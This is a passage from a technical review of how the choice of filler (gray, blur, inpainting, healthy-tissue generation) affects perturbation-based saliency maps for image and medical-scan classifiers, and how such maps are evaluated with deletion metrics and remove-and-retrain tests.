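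On 1,000 images, the older search had a saliency metric of 1.097 with blur and 0.912 with random colour. With the GAN, it ranged from 0.535 to 1.426 depending on the cut-off, and the lowest and best score had a localization error of 79.1 per cent. FIDO scored 0.763 with blur, 0.784 with random colour and −0.092 with the GAN. Replacing the better of the two simple fillers with the GAN therefore improved the score by at most 0.38 under the older search and by 0.86 under FIDO, so the benefit of a filler depends on the search method used with it.

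The localization results differed between the two sets of images by more than one would expect from chance. FIDO with the GAN had an error of 52.1 per cent on these 1,000 images and 57.0 per cent on all 50,000. Its error was slightly lower than that of random colour on the small set, but six points higher on the large one.

### Three methods with and without an inpainter

Agarwal and Nguyen tested methods that use the filler in different ways, and added a G to the name of each version that used an inpainter.

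Sliding patch (SP) is the occlusion method of Zeiler and Fergus, here with a gray square of 29 by 29 pixels that moves three pixels at a time. LIME divides the image into 50 superpixels and grays out a random set of them 1,000 times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the class probability from which superpixels are visible, and the model's coefficients form the map. Meaningful perturbation (MP) searches for a small region to blur.

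In preliminary tests, adding an inpainter didn't improve the original version of MP, so Agarwal and Nguyen simplified the search and called the result MP2. MP2 starts with the whole image and removes two cells of a 28 by 28 grid at a time, picking those with the largest gradients, until the class probability falls to chance. The fair comparison is between MP2 and MP2-G, since MP uses a different search.

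A photograph of a freight car shows how much the filler can matter for a single mask. ResNet-50 gave the original a probability of 0.832. This fell to 0.391 when a gray square covered part of the car, but was 0.840 when DeepFill continued the car across the same gap. One of LIME's masks hid the background and left the car visible. The probability was 0.003 when the background was gray and 0.898 when it was inpainted.

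Agarwal and Nguyen ran every method on photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, 2,000 from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes. The baseline row uses a box around the whole image for localization and a random map for the other scores. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Method | Localization error, ImageNet | Deletion metric, ImageNet | Deletion metric, Places365 | Saliency metric, ImageNet |
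|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.7% | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.329 |
| SP | 41.9% | 0.200 | 0.256 | 0.377 |
| SP-G | 38.95% | 0.177 | 0.194 | 0.312 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.119 |
| LIME-G | 26.55% | 0.117 | 0.158 | 0.116 |
| MP | 29.35% | 0.165 | 0.201 | 0.118 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 0.153 | 0.198 | 0.089 |
| MP2-G | 24.03% | 0.131 | 0.187 | 0.054 |
| FIDO with DeepFill | 27.9% | 0.164 | 0.199 | 0.107 |

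The inpainter improved all three methods on every score in the table, and Agarwal and Nguyen also report improvements on the saliency metric for Places365. The deletion results are the most convincing because the deletion metric replaces pixels with gray, as the original SP and LIME do. If sharing a filler with the metric gives a method an advantage, the original versions had it, but the inpainted versions still scored better.

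Some of the gains are very small. MP2 and MP2-G differ in localization by 0.37 points, or about seven photographs out of 2,000. Changing the search from MP to MP2, with no inpainter involved, gained almost five points. SP-G does slightly better than a box around the whole image if that baseline is 39.7 per cent, but the caption of the paper's table gives it as 38.56 per cent. If the caption is right, SP-G does slightly worse than the box.

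The paper's text states that MP2-G outperformed all the other algorithms on the deletion metric, where lower scores are better, but in its table LIME-G has the lowest score on both datasets.

### What gray does outside the object

To explain the gains, Agarwal and Nguyen moved a 53-by-53-pixel patch across 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how much the class probability changed when the patch was outside the object's bounding box. A gray patch changed it by 0.09 on average, and an inpainted patch by 0.04. In a photograph of a nail, the probability started to fall while the gray patch was still far from the nail, so the map showed a large blob around it.

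They attribute the extra change to the unrealistic look of the gray patches. But some of it may come from the classifier using the background, which an inpainted patch would largely restore, as in the ptarmigan example. The experiment can't separate these two effects, so 0.09 is an upper limit on the average effect of the gray itself only if the classifier never benefits from losing real background.

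The evidence from LIME is stronger. Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 of its gray-masked images, 500 from each of 200 photographs, and recorded the most probable label for each. Jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods (a fungus) made up about 20.5 per cent of the labels. An even spread over the 1,000 classes would give these three 0.3 per cent. When the same masked regions were inpainted instead, the labels were spread nearly evenly. Use of the background couldn't plausibly make a classifier label photographs of both dogs and nails as mazes. However, the 200 photographs weren't a random sample. They were the 100 on which LIME-G was most stable relative to LIME and the 100 on which it was least stable, so the percentage for ordinary photographs could differ.

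### Removing a bird completely

Agarwal and Nguyen separately tested how well each filler erases an object. They used a segmentation network to outline the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, filled the outline in four ways, and passed the results to Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier. Inception-v3 had correctly identified 92.3 per cent of the original photographs.

| Filler inside the bird's outline | Images still classified correctly |
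|---|---|
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Gray | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

The paper's introduction states that photographs with a blurred or grayed-out object remain three times more recognizable than inpainted ones. That is right for blur, but the ratio for gray is only 1.5. The introduction also doesn't mention that noise removed the class evidence better than inpainting did.

A low percentage doesn't prove that a filler is neutral, though. Noise leaves the bird's outline visible and may lower the percentage by pushing the classifier towards unrelated classes. Inpainting leaves a normal photograph of the bird's habitat, and some of the 8.9 per cent may be correct guesses based on it. If the classifier used the background, even an ideal filler would give a percentage above chance, so the best filler isn't necessarily the one with the lowest percentage.

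The result for blur reveals a flaw in meaningful perturbation (MP). Agarwal and Nguyen blurred each of their 2,000 ImageNet photographs completely, at the strength MP uses, and the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32. For one photograph in their figure, it was 0.929. When the probability stays that high, no mask can destroy the prediction, because even blurring the whole image leaves enough detail for the classifier to recognize the class.

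### Stability when the settings change

A map that changes completely with the random seed or the patch size is a poor guide to the classifier. Agarwal and Nguyen ran SP with five patch sizes from 5 to 53 pixels, LIME with five random seeds, and MP2 with three mask resolutions, and used three measures of similarity to compare the resulting maps. The inpainter increased similarity most for LIME. The rank correlation between LIME maps from different seeds rose from 0.155 to 0.379 with 150 superpixels and 500 samples, and from 0.573 to 0.667 with 50 superpixels.

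The inpainter gave higher similarity in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the two exceptions, it lowered SP's rank correlation across patch sizes, from 0.404 to 0.317 on ImageNet and from 0.452 to 0.332 on Places365. These drops are much too large to be chance in averages over 1,000 images, although Agarwal and Nguyen describe SP and SP-G as on par here because the results varied a lot between images. The correlations probably fell because DeepFill restores a 5-by-5-pixel gap almost perfectly, so the map at that patch size is almost all noise and its ranking has little in common with the ranking for large patches.

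For LIME, the gain comes from a wider range of outputs. Many of the gray-masked images had a class probability near zero whichever superpixels the mask hid, so the linear model had almost nothing to fit. In one photograph of a kuvasz, a white sheepdog, the inpainted images kept a high probability except when the mask covered the dog's eye, and all five LIME-G maps marked the eye. On photographs of birds and medium-sized objects, however, LIME was often more stable than LIME-G. In the examples the paper shows, the inpainted images kept high probabilities whatever the mask hid, so the linear model again had little to fit.

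### A newer inpainter and a different result

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, repeated the LIME comparison on Inception-v3 with LaMa, a newer inpainter whose layers process the entire width of the image at once. The table gives their results, with the saliency metric averaged over 100 images. Agreement measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly ten runs of the method rank the top ten superpixels.

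| Filler in LIME | Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) | Saliency metric (lower is better) | Agreement between runs (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour of the superpixel | 30.5 | −1.625 | 0.889 |
| DeepFill | 56.5 | −1.637 | 0.723 |
| LaMa | 6.7 | −1.766 | 0.852 |

DeepFill's images were further from real photographs than images filled with flat patches of colour, and DeepFill made LIME much less stable. Agarwal and Nguyen found the reverse for stability. One reason could be a difference in the ordinary filler. Agarwal and Nguyen describe LIME as greying out superpixels, whereas Lindl and colleagues filled each superpixel with its own mean colour. Mean colours keep a coarse mosaic of the original picture, so they probably push the classifier towards "jigsaw puzzle" less often than grey does. Like blur, they also leave some of the removed content in place.

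The stability test also changed more than the filler. For both inpainters, but not for the mean colour, Lindl and colleagues enlarged every mask by five pixels on each side, so neighbouring superpixels overlapped. They suggest that the inpainters' maps were less stable partly because of this overlap and partly because the content an inpainter generates for one superpixel depends on which others are hidden.

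The second cause would remain even with a perfect inpainter, as the earlier example of two identical pixels shows. The classifier averages the two pixels, which both have the value 1. With a zero filler, the output is 1 with both pixels visible, 0.5 with one and 0 with neither. A linear model with a coefficient of 0.5 for each pixel fits these outputs exactly. With a conditional filler, the output is 1 unless both pixels are hidden, because the filler can recover either pixel from the other. The best linear fit, with equal weight on all four masks, again has coefficients of 0.5, but it misses every output by 0.25. Because of these errors, the coefficients depend on which random masks LIME draws, so a conditional filler can make LIME less stable by accurately inferring hidden pixels from visible ones.

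LaMa scored 0.14 better than the mean colour on the saliency metric. This is modest evidence, because there were only 100 images and scores varied widely between them. Enlarging the masks by three pixels improved LaMa's score to −1.816, but enlarging them by eight gave −1.692, which is worse than with no enlargement.

Lindl and colleagues enlarged the masks because superpixels often miss the edge of an object. In a photograph of rose hips, LaMa rebuilt the hidden fruit from the thin rims that remained visible, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. With masks eight pixels wider, LaMa filled the gap with background and the confidence dropped sharply. The better the inpainter, the more carefully the mask must cover the object. Simple fillers can fail where LaMa succeeds. In a photograph of an adhesive bandage, none of eight rules for choosing a flat colour made LIME rank the bandage first,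 but inpainting with LaMa did. Lindl and colleagues attribute such failures to a fill colour too close to the original or to a superpixel whose outline reveals its content.

### Keep the object or delete it?

Chang and colleagues prefer preservation, which keeps the important region and fills in the rest. Agarwal and Nguyen argue that this is the wrong task for an inpainter. DeepFill was trained to fill gaps from their surroundings, but preservation requires it to generate a whole background from the object in the middle. They tested DeepFill on 50 photographs of birds. It produced realistic scenery when they removed the bird, but when they removed the background instead, it filled the scene with feathers and beaks copied from the bird.

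Those feathers are evidence for the class, so if the filler adds more bird to the image, the classifier may keep its prediction even when the preserved region isn't enough by itself. Chang and colleagues had speculated that background texture might be easier for a generative model to fit, but these examples suggest the opposite. Newer models have related difficulties. Besides adding objects to large gaps, Stable Diffusion struggles to fill single pixels scattered over an image, according to *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, and FIDO's random masks can produce such holes.

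Agarwal and Nguyen's table doesn't support their conclusion that deletion suits inpainters better. MP2-G scores better than FIDO, but the two methods also use different searches. MP2, which blurs instead of inpainting, already beats FIDO on every ImageNet score. A proper test would use the same search and inpainter with both objectives. Chang and colleagues did that with FIDO and preferred preservation, but they compared the maps only by eye.

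Agarwal and Nguyen also write that FIDO did worse than most methods that don't use an inpainter. In the original study this was true of localization, but FIDO with the GAN had the best score of all the methods on the saliency metric. In their own experiments, FIDO beat MP, the method it extends, on all five scores.

The two objectives should also produce maps of different sizes when the inpainter is strong. Suppose an object has ten parts, the classifier needs about five of them, and the inpainter can redraw all ten from any one. Deletion has to remove all ten parts before the prediction fails, while preservation has to keep only one. With gray filler, both masks would cover about half the object. Someone who saw only the inpainted maps might wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the whole object, or that it uses only one part.

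### PredDiff on handwritten digits

Comparing conditional and marginal sampling, with many draws for each, would come closer to testing the averaging formula. In *PredDiff*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021) made both kinds of map for a network that recognizes handwritten digits with 97.8 per cent accuracy. They divided each digit into about 50 superpixels and averaged over 600 fillers. The conditional fillers came from a VAE and the marginal ones from the training images. They present the pairs of maps only to give a qualitative impression of how much the filler matters and leave a detailed comparison to later work, so the experiment doesn't show which filler is better.

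Its main contribution is a way to measure how two regions work together:

interaction of two regions = score with both hidden − score with only the first hidden − score with only the second hidden.

In their example, the output is 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1, and here both are 1. Hiding either one changes nothing, so each scores 0. Hiding both lowers the average output to 0.75, so the interaction is 0.25. Measuring interactions reveals duplicates that the one-at-a-time scores miss, such as the dog's two eyes. For the digits, Blücher and colleagues took the highest-scoring superpixel and mapped its interaction with each of the others.

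The choice of filler also affects the interaction between regions. When only one region is hidden, the formula draws its filler without conditioning on the other region. Each of the two identical pixels that the classifier averages then scores 0.5 alone, and the pair scores 1, so the interaction is 0. This is correct because the classifier only adds the pixels, and the duplication is in the data. If the filler were conditioned on the other pixel, each pixel would score 0 alone and the interaction would be 1.

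Blücher and colleagues think that occlusion and inpainting with a single filler may be unreliable, because neither averages over what the region could contain. They also note that generating convincing content is very hard when most of an image is missing, and that PDA avoids much of this problem by hiding only one region at a time. FIDO starts by removing about half of the pixels, and LIME hides about half of the superpixels on average, so both make inpainting harder than a sliding patch does.

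### What a change of filler can isolate

SP and SP-G use the same patches, positions and classifier, so any difference between their maps must come from the filler. But DeepFill's content differs from gray in several ways at once. It looks realistic, matches the surroundings, and sometimes restores the object.

The local average in Chang's study helps to separate these properties because it matches the surrounding colour but has no realistic texture. Changing from the mean colour to the local average improved the saliency metric by 0.29, and changing from the local average to the GAN improved it by another 0.56. About a third of the total gain came from a rule that needs no neural network. The local average had the best localization of the six fillers. Neither study included patches from other photographs, which would be realistic without matching the scene, so the remaining gain could come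 from realism, a better match or restored objects. Neither study tested several fillers for the same mask, so their results don't show whether averaging over fillers helps.

Changing the filler also can't establish which of two maps describes the classifier correctly. When the background scores lower with an inpainter than with gray, an experimenter could test whether the classifier uses the background by moving the object to a different but equally realistic scene. If the probability falls, the classifier was using the background, and the inpainter map failed to show this.

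## Medical scans and fillers drawn from healthy tissue

It isn't obvious what should replace a dog's ear in a photograph, but the choice is clearer for a lesion (an area of diseased or damaged tissue) on a medical scan, because without the lesion the tissue there would be healthy. Several research groups have therefore used fillers meant to show healthy tissue whatever surrounds the gap, which changes what the importance score means.

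### Two distributions for the same gap

For region i of a scan, the two fillers come from

ordinary conditional filler: p(xᵢ | x∖i)

healthy filler: p(xᵢ | x∖i, region i is healthy).

If q is the probability that the region contains a lesion, given the rest of the scan, then

ordinary filler = q × p(xᵢ | x∖i, region i has a lesion) + (1 − q) × healthy filler.

The two are nearly the same when q is close to 0. They differ most when the visible part of the scan makes a lesion likely, for example, when the mask covers the middle of a lesion but leaves its rim visible.

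In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives a scan a 0.9 probability of being diseased. The probability stays at 0.9 if the filler contains lesion tissue and falls to 0.1 if the filler is healthy tissue.

| Removed region | Chance of a lesion in the ordinary filler | Averaged probability, ordinary | Weight of evidence, ordinary | Weight of evidence, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lesion, rim visible | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 6.34 |
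| Whole lesion and a margin | 0.10 | 0.18 | 5.36 | 6.34 |

With the ordinary filler, the score measures what the region adds to the evidence still visible, so it is low when the visible rim is enough to reveal the lesion. Switching to the healthy filler makes the score measure how far the prediction would fall if the region were healthy. This filler doesn't treat the region as unknown, so the average prediction over its samples is no longer the one given by the law of total probability.

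A healthy filler also reveals little about a healthy scan. Suppose the classifier gives the scan a 0.1 probability of disease, and the ordinary filler contains a lesion 1 per cent of the time. Averaged over ordinary fillers, the probability rises to 0.108, so the region gets a weight of evidence of −0.12, which is slight evidence against disease. The healthy filler replaces the region with similar healthy tissue, so the score is 0.

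The 6.34 for the middle of the lesion rests on a doubtful assumption about the classifier's output on a ring of diseased tissue around a healthy centre. Such rings hardly ever occur, so the real output is hard to predict. The filler is also uncertain because, in practice, researchers generate it with a model trained only on healthy scans, which contain no lesion rims. The model therefore extrapolates when it generates tissue next to one.

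### Brain scans of HIV patients

The earliest medical test of conditional sampling used the ordinary filler. Zintgraf and colleagues applied prediction difference analysis to brain scans of 100 HIV patients and 70 healthy people in Amsterdam. Each scan was a three-dimensional map of fractional anisotropy, which measures how strongly water in the tissue diffuses in one direction. Microscopic damage tends to lower this measure. The classifier was a logistic regression trained on 12 slices per scan and equal numbers of patients and controls. It reached 69.3 per cent accuracy in cross-validation, where guessing would give 50.

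They used a Gaussian conditional with k = 3 and l = 7, so they drew 27 hidden voxels (3D pixels) given the 316 around them. They also conditioned on location, using the position in a 20 by 20 by 20 grid over the brain. They judged by eye that this made the results slightly easier to interpret.

The maps of four patients and four controls showed distinct patterns for the two groups, and were less scattered than a plot of the regression weights, which is the same for every person. Zintgraf and colleagues claim no medical validity for these results, which they did not analyze with medical experts. They note that the maps can be expected to approach the true difference between the groups only as the classifier improves. The classifier they used is wrong for three people in ten.

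Because the classifier was linear, its regression weights show exactly which voxels affect the output, which nobody can read off a deep network. Zintgraf's team could have used the weights to test the maps, but treated them as a competing explanation instead.

The ordinary filler works poorly when damage covers a wide area, and training on healthy scans might not help much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a healthy voxel averages 0.50, that damage has lowered a whole region to 0.40, and that neighbouring voxels in healthy brains have a correlation of 0.9. For a hidden voxel beside a visible one at 0.40, a Gaussian fitted only to healthy brains predicts 0.50 + 0.9 × (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.41, because the visible damage lowers the prediction. In a linear classifier, the voxel's score is then a tenth of what it would be with the healthy average of 0.50 as filler. For diffuse disease, the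 mask has to be large enough that the visible surroundings have little effect on the prediction.

### Autoencoders trained on healthy images

Uzunova, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable explanations of black box classifiers applied on medical images*, defined deleting a lesion as replacing it with its healthy-looking equivalent, which they generated with a variational autoencoder (VAE). They tested the method on retinal scans and on brain scans with lesions, and reported better results than with four established methods.

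According to the survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), the VAE was trained only on healthy people, on the assumption that it would then reconstruct a diseased image as the nearest healthy one. The VAE filler gave better maps than blur, which worked only for small structures, and a constant filler gave the worst. This compares fillers within the same kind of mask search, so it is more direct evidence for healthy fillers than most later work provides. The survey adds that none of the methods produced satisfactory explanations.

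The VAE receives the whole image, including the lesion, so its output is not a sample conditioned only on the visible pixels. Like blur, it can carry traces of the removed content into the filler. An inpainter that receives only the visible pixels avoids this problem.

### Mammograms

Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, applied such an inpainter to mammograms (breast X-rays). They argue that blur and noise create anatomically implausible tissue that may itself look diseased. Their inpainter, trained only on healthy scans, fills a hole from its edges inwards, using only visible or already filled pixels. It produces one filler per mask, with no averaging.

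The classifier's task was to separate healthy scans from scans with a mass, a lump that experts had outlined. The training set had 1,231 scans with masses and 2,000 healthy ones, and the test set had 334 and 778. For each scan, the method searches for a small, smooth mask whose inpainting lowers the probability of a mass. (Minimizing the formula as printed would raise that probability, so its signs are probably reversed.)

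To check the filler separately, Major's team measured the classifier's AUC, the probability that a random scan with a mass scores higher than a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.89 on the original scans, 0.88 after inpainting random holes in healthy scans, and 0.83 after inpainting inside the masses. They take this as evidence that inpainting affects the classifier only where it replaces diseased tissue.

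But an AUC of 0.83 is high for scans whose masses were supposed to have been removed. If the classifier used only the masses and the inpainter had erased them, the AUC would be about 0.5. The random holes may have left part of each mass in place, or the classifier may use tissue outside the outlines. It may also use differences between the source datasets. A follow-up paper, *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (Lenis, Major and colleagues, 2020), reports that the healthy scans came from an older collection and the scans with masses from a later, curated edition of it. If the two editions differ in processing, the classifier could separate them without using the masses, and no filler inside the outline would change that.

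The next table gives the distance in pixels between each map and the expert outline, on scans of 576 by 448 pixels. The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from any point on one shape to the nearest point on the other. Class activation mapping produces a coarse map from the last layers of the network and, like the gradient map, needs no filler.

| Map | Distance between centres | Hausdorff distance | Share of the breast covered |
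|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy inpainting | 137 | 227 | 2% |
| Healthy inpainting, no size or smoothness terms | 163 | 328 | not given |
| Class activation map, top 10 per cent | 144 | 232 | 10% |
| Gradient map, top 10 per cent | 166 | 329 | 10% |

The maps are closer to the masses than the alternatives are, but 137 pixels is still a large distance, nearly a quarter of the scan's longer side. The advantage also depends on the terms that keep the mask small and smooth. Without those terms, the same inpainter gave almost the same distances as the gradient map.

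Major and colleagues didn't run their search with blur or noise because they considered those fillers unsuitable for mammograms. Their results compare a method that removes tissue with two that don't, so they don't measure how much healthy inpainting improves on a cruder filler.

In their examples, the maps mark the edges of the masses. They find this reasonable because the edge distinguishes a mass from its surroundings. The emphasis on edges could also come from the inpainter, because a mask that left the edge visible might not lower the probability enough, whatever tissue the inpainter put in the middle.

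Lenis and colleagues trained a second network to produce the mask directly, using the same kind of inpainter during training. The Hausdorff distance was 188 pixels, compared with 241 or more for two gradient-based methods. The maps located 45 per cent of the masses, compared with at most 30 per cent for the other methods, although an overlap of just one eighth of the combined area counted as locating a mass. This time, inpainting the masses lowered the AUC only to 0.86. They also applied the method to chest X-rays of tuberculosis patients, but had no expert outlines for these, so they could report only that the maps covered a small area, about 6 per cent of the image.

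### Diffusion models and healthy tissue

Diffusion models can now generate healthy tissue that radiologists find fairly convincing, though most of this work was not done to explain classifiers. Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, trained a diffusion model only on mammograms without findings and used the RePaint procedure to refill the boxes experts had drawn around lesions. Because the mask covers the whole box, there is usually little of the lesion left for the model to extend into the filled area.

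A radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 of these images and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which were which. The generated images scored slightly lower on overall realism and on how healthy the tissue in the box looked. In a separate assessment by six radiologists, ratings fell as the refilled area grew. This is a problem for attribution, because a mask has to be large to hide a large lesion completely.

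Garcia's team added the images to the training data of four classifiers, which then missed slightly fewer lesions. They argued that comparing a classifier's predictions on each original and its healthy version, which is how a healthy-filler map is made, reveals little about what the classifier has learned, so they chose not to do it.

In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked six vision-language models whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding. When a model answered correctly, they used a diffusion editor called RadEdit to refill the expert's box around the finding with tissue that lacked it. They kept the case only if this edit changed the answer and edits outside the box did not.

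When the models had to answer directly, 1,880 cases passed, roughly one in ten of the correct answers. Some of the rest failed for reasons other than the model using the wrong evidence. Every X-ray in the set had the finding in question, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would often be right and would rarely change its answer. RadEdit may also have failed to remove some findings.

Xiong's team then compared fillers in their own attribution method, which removes one anatomical region, such as a lung, at a time and reports the region whose removal most lowers the probability of the answer. The table shows how well the reported region overlaps with the expert's box on a subset of the cases that passed. Precision is the share of the reported region inside the expert's box, and recall is the share of the box that the reported region covers.

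| Filler | Overlap | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 45.6% | 60.2% | 71.6% |
| Healthy tissue | 41.1% | 61.5% | 62.8% |
| Tissue with a different disease | 32.2% | 57.9% | 47.4% |

Black rectangles did better than healthy tissue, even though the researchers had selected the cases by their response to RadEdit, which should have favoured RadEdit's filler. The gap was similar across all 1,880 cases, with 37.9 per cent for black rectangles and 32.3 per cent for healthy tissue. This is the clearest result against healthy fillers, but it concerns regions as large as a lung, which are the hardest to refill convincingly. The advantage of black rectangles also came from recall, not precision, which would fit a tendency to select larger regions, because a large black rectangle disturbs the output more.

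A more general objection applies to any generated filler. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) point out that such methods explain one black box with another, which makes it hard to separate the classifier's behaviour from the generator's. If a lesion scores low, the classifier may not rely on it, or the generator may have left part of it in the image.

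Their alternative changes a scan that the classifier labels healthy, using pixel values from the important regions of a similar diseased scan, until the classifier labels it diseased. This needs no generative model, but the tool that finds those important regions covers parts of the scan with a fixed value, typically zero, so the method still depends on a filler.

### What expert outlines can confirm

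An expert's outline lets researchers check whether a mask covers the whole lesion, and a radiologist can judge whether the new tissue looks healthy. Synthetic lesions allow a stricter test. *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models* (2025) describes brain scans with artificial damage, where the model's reconstruction can be compared with the original healthy scan. This comparison isn't possible for the dog's ear, because no photograph shows the same dog without that ear.

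An outline of diseased tissue may not show what the classifier uses. A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is often treated by inserting a tube into the chest, so a classifier can learn to recognize the tube. In one X-ray in *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a classifier had wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, and the maps from all four explanation methods pointed to the chest tube. A map like that would count as a failure when scored against the outline, even if it described the classifier correctly.

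The two fillers would probably treat the chest tube differently. An ordinary inpainter can continue the tube across the gap from its visible ends, so the tube gets a low score. A model trained on healthy people, few of whom have chest tubes, is more likely to replace the tube with lung, so the tube gets a high score. A healthy filler could therefore be better at exposing this kind of shortcut, but a high score would mean only that the region contains something unusual in healthy scans, which may or may not be disease.

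None of these studies compares the ordinary and the healthy conditional on the same classifier. Both mammography papers describe their maps as suitable for use in radiology, but radiologists did not use them in either study. To compare the fillers directly, researchers could insert artificial lesions into healthy scans, then run one classifier with both fillers while varying how much of each lesion the mask covers. This would show whether the scores diverge as they do in the invented example.

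## How maps are scored, and how the scoring filler affects the result

An experimenter who adds an artificial lesion to an image knows where the damage is, but not which pixels the classifier uses. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if anyone knew which pixels mattered to the classifier, there would be no need to estimate them. Researchers therefore score maps with substitute measures, such as the overlap with a hand-drawn box, the deletion metric or a statistical test on each region.

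Computer-generated images let maps be scored against something closer to a known answer. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) removes single body parts from artificial birds and compares the classifier's outputs. The image generator draws what is behind a missing wing, so nobody has to guess it. However, a method that does well on artificial birds may do worse on photographs.

### A deletion curve worked by hand

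Suppose an image has three pixels, each with the value 1. Across all images, each pixel averages 0, the first two pixels are always identical, and the third is independent of them. The classifier's output is f = 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.3x₃, which is 1 for this image.

Removing one pixel at a time with a zero filler gives scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so the zero map ranks the pixels 1, 3, 2. A conditional filler recovers pixel 1 from pixel 2, and vice versa, because the two are identical, so the scores are 0, 0 and 0.3. The conditional map ranks pixel 3 first and ties pixels 1 and 2, and we can break the tie by putting pixel 1 ahead of pixel 2.

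The deletion metric scores each map by removing the image's pixels in the order the map ranks them, so it also needs a filler to replace them. The table gives the classifier's output as pixels are removed, and the area under the resulting curve.

| Map | Filler in the metric | None removed | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero map | Zero | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 |
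| Conditional map | Zero | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Zero map | Conditional | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Conditional map | Conditional | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.63 |

Each map wins when the metric uses the filler that produced it. Breaking the tie the other way doesn't change either winner.

### Scoring with the filler under dispute

The usual deletion metric replaces pixels with gray, black or the mean colour, the fillers that conditional sampling is meant to improve on. A low score may mean that the map found the important pixels, or that it gave the highest ranks to the pixels whose replacement most disturbs the classifier. Filling the deleted pixels with an inpainter produces more realistic images, and *IBO* (2024) does this with a diffusion model for microscope images of tissue. But the scores may then favour maps made with the same or a similar inpainter, as Chang and colleagues conceded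 about their own removal test.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) shows how large this advantage can be. It adds a correction for out-of-distribution images to both the deletion metric and RISE, a method that averages over many random masks. On ResNet-50, the corrected RISE scored 14 per cent lower than the original on the ordinary deletion metric and 25 per cent lower on the corrected one. On VGG16, the gains were 7 and 16 per cent. The improvement is probably real, since it also appears with the ordinary metric, but its size depends heavily on which metric is used.

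### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to cancel the filler's effect by training a classifier on images that contain it. In their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), they use one attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image. They replace the top-ranked share with the mean colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method, because it means the removed pixels held information a network could have learned from. They trained five networks for each setting.

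Their control experiment is strong evidence against using deletion scores without retraining. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of the original ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information about the class was still in the images, so the original network must have failed mainly because it had never seen images like them.

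Under ROAR, three common gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking. Two variants did far better. Both compute gradients for many noisy copies of the image, then either combine the squared gradients or take the variance of the gradients.

The weakness of ROAR, as Hooker's team acknowledge, is that it tests a new network instead of the original. In their toy example, all 16 features share a common noise term, but only four carry information about the class. As the worst possible ranking, they put the 12 uninformative features first. Removing these features quickly reduced accuracy without retraining, but had no effect with retraining. The original model did depend on them, because a least-squares model can use the 12 features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. Hooker and colleagues nevertheless treat the quick drop as an error of the older test.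 Retraining missed this dependence because it measured what the data contain rather than what the original model used.

ROAR also rewards compact masks. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed a random half of each image in a collection of bird photographs. The retrained network was right 71 per cent of the time when they removed scattered pixels, and 28 per cent when they removed a single rectangle. Neither mask used the classifier. They then blurred existing attribution maps, and the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring doesn't use the classifier either, so it can't add information about it. But blurring could average out noise and make a ranking more accurate, so some of these improvements may reflect better maps.

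### Hiding the shape of the mask

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, much as Senetaire and colleagues' classifier could infer the class from the selector's mask. Accuracy then stays high even when the object has been removed using a good map, and the map gets a bad score.

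Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much class information leaks through the masks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network that saw the full images.

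Their remedy is a filler that makes the holes hard to find. Each removed pixel gets the value

1/6 × (sum of its four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of its four diagonal neighbours) + a little random noise.

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves the equations for all of them together. This noisy linear imputation is a very simple conditional filler that needs no training. However, it can't restore a missing feature such as an eye.

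Rong's team ranked eight attribution methods with a constant filler and with the linear one, and checked whether different versions of the test gave similar rankings. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rankings compared | Constant filler | Noisy linear filler |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
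| Most against least important pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
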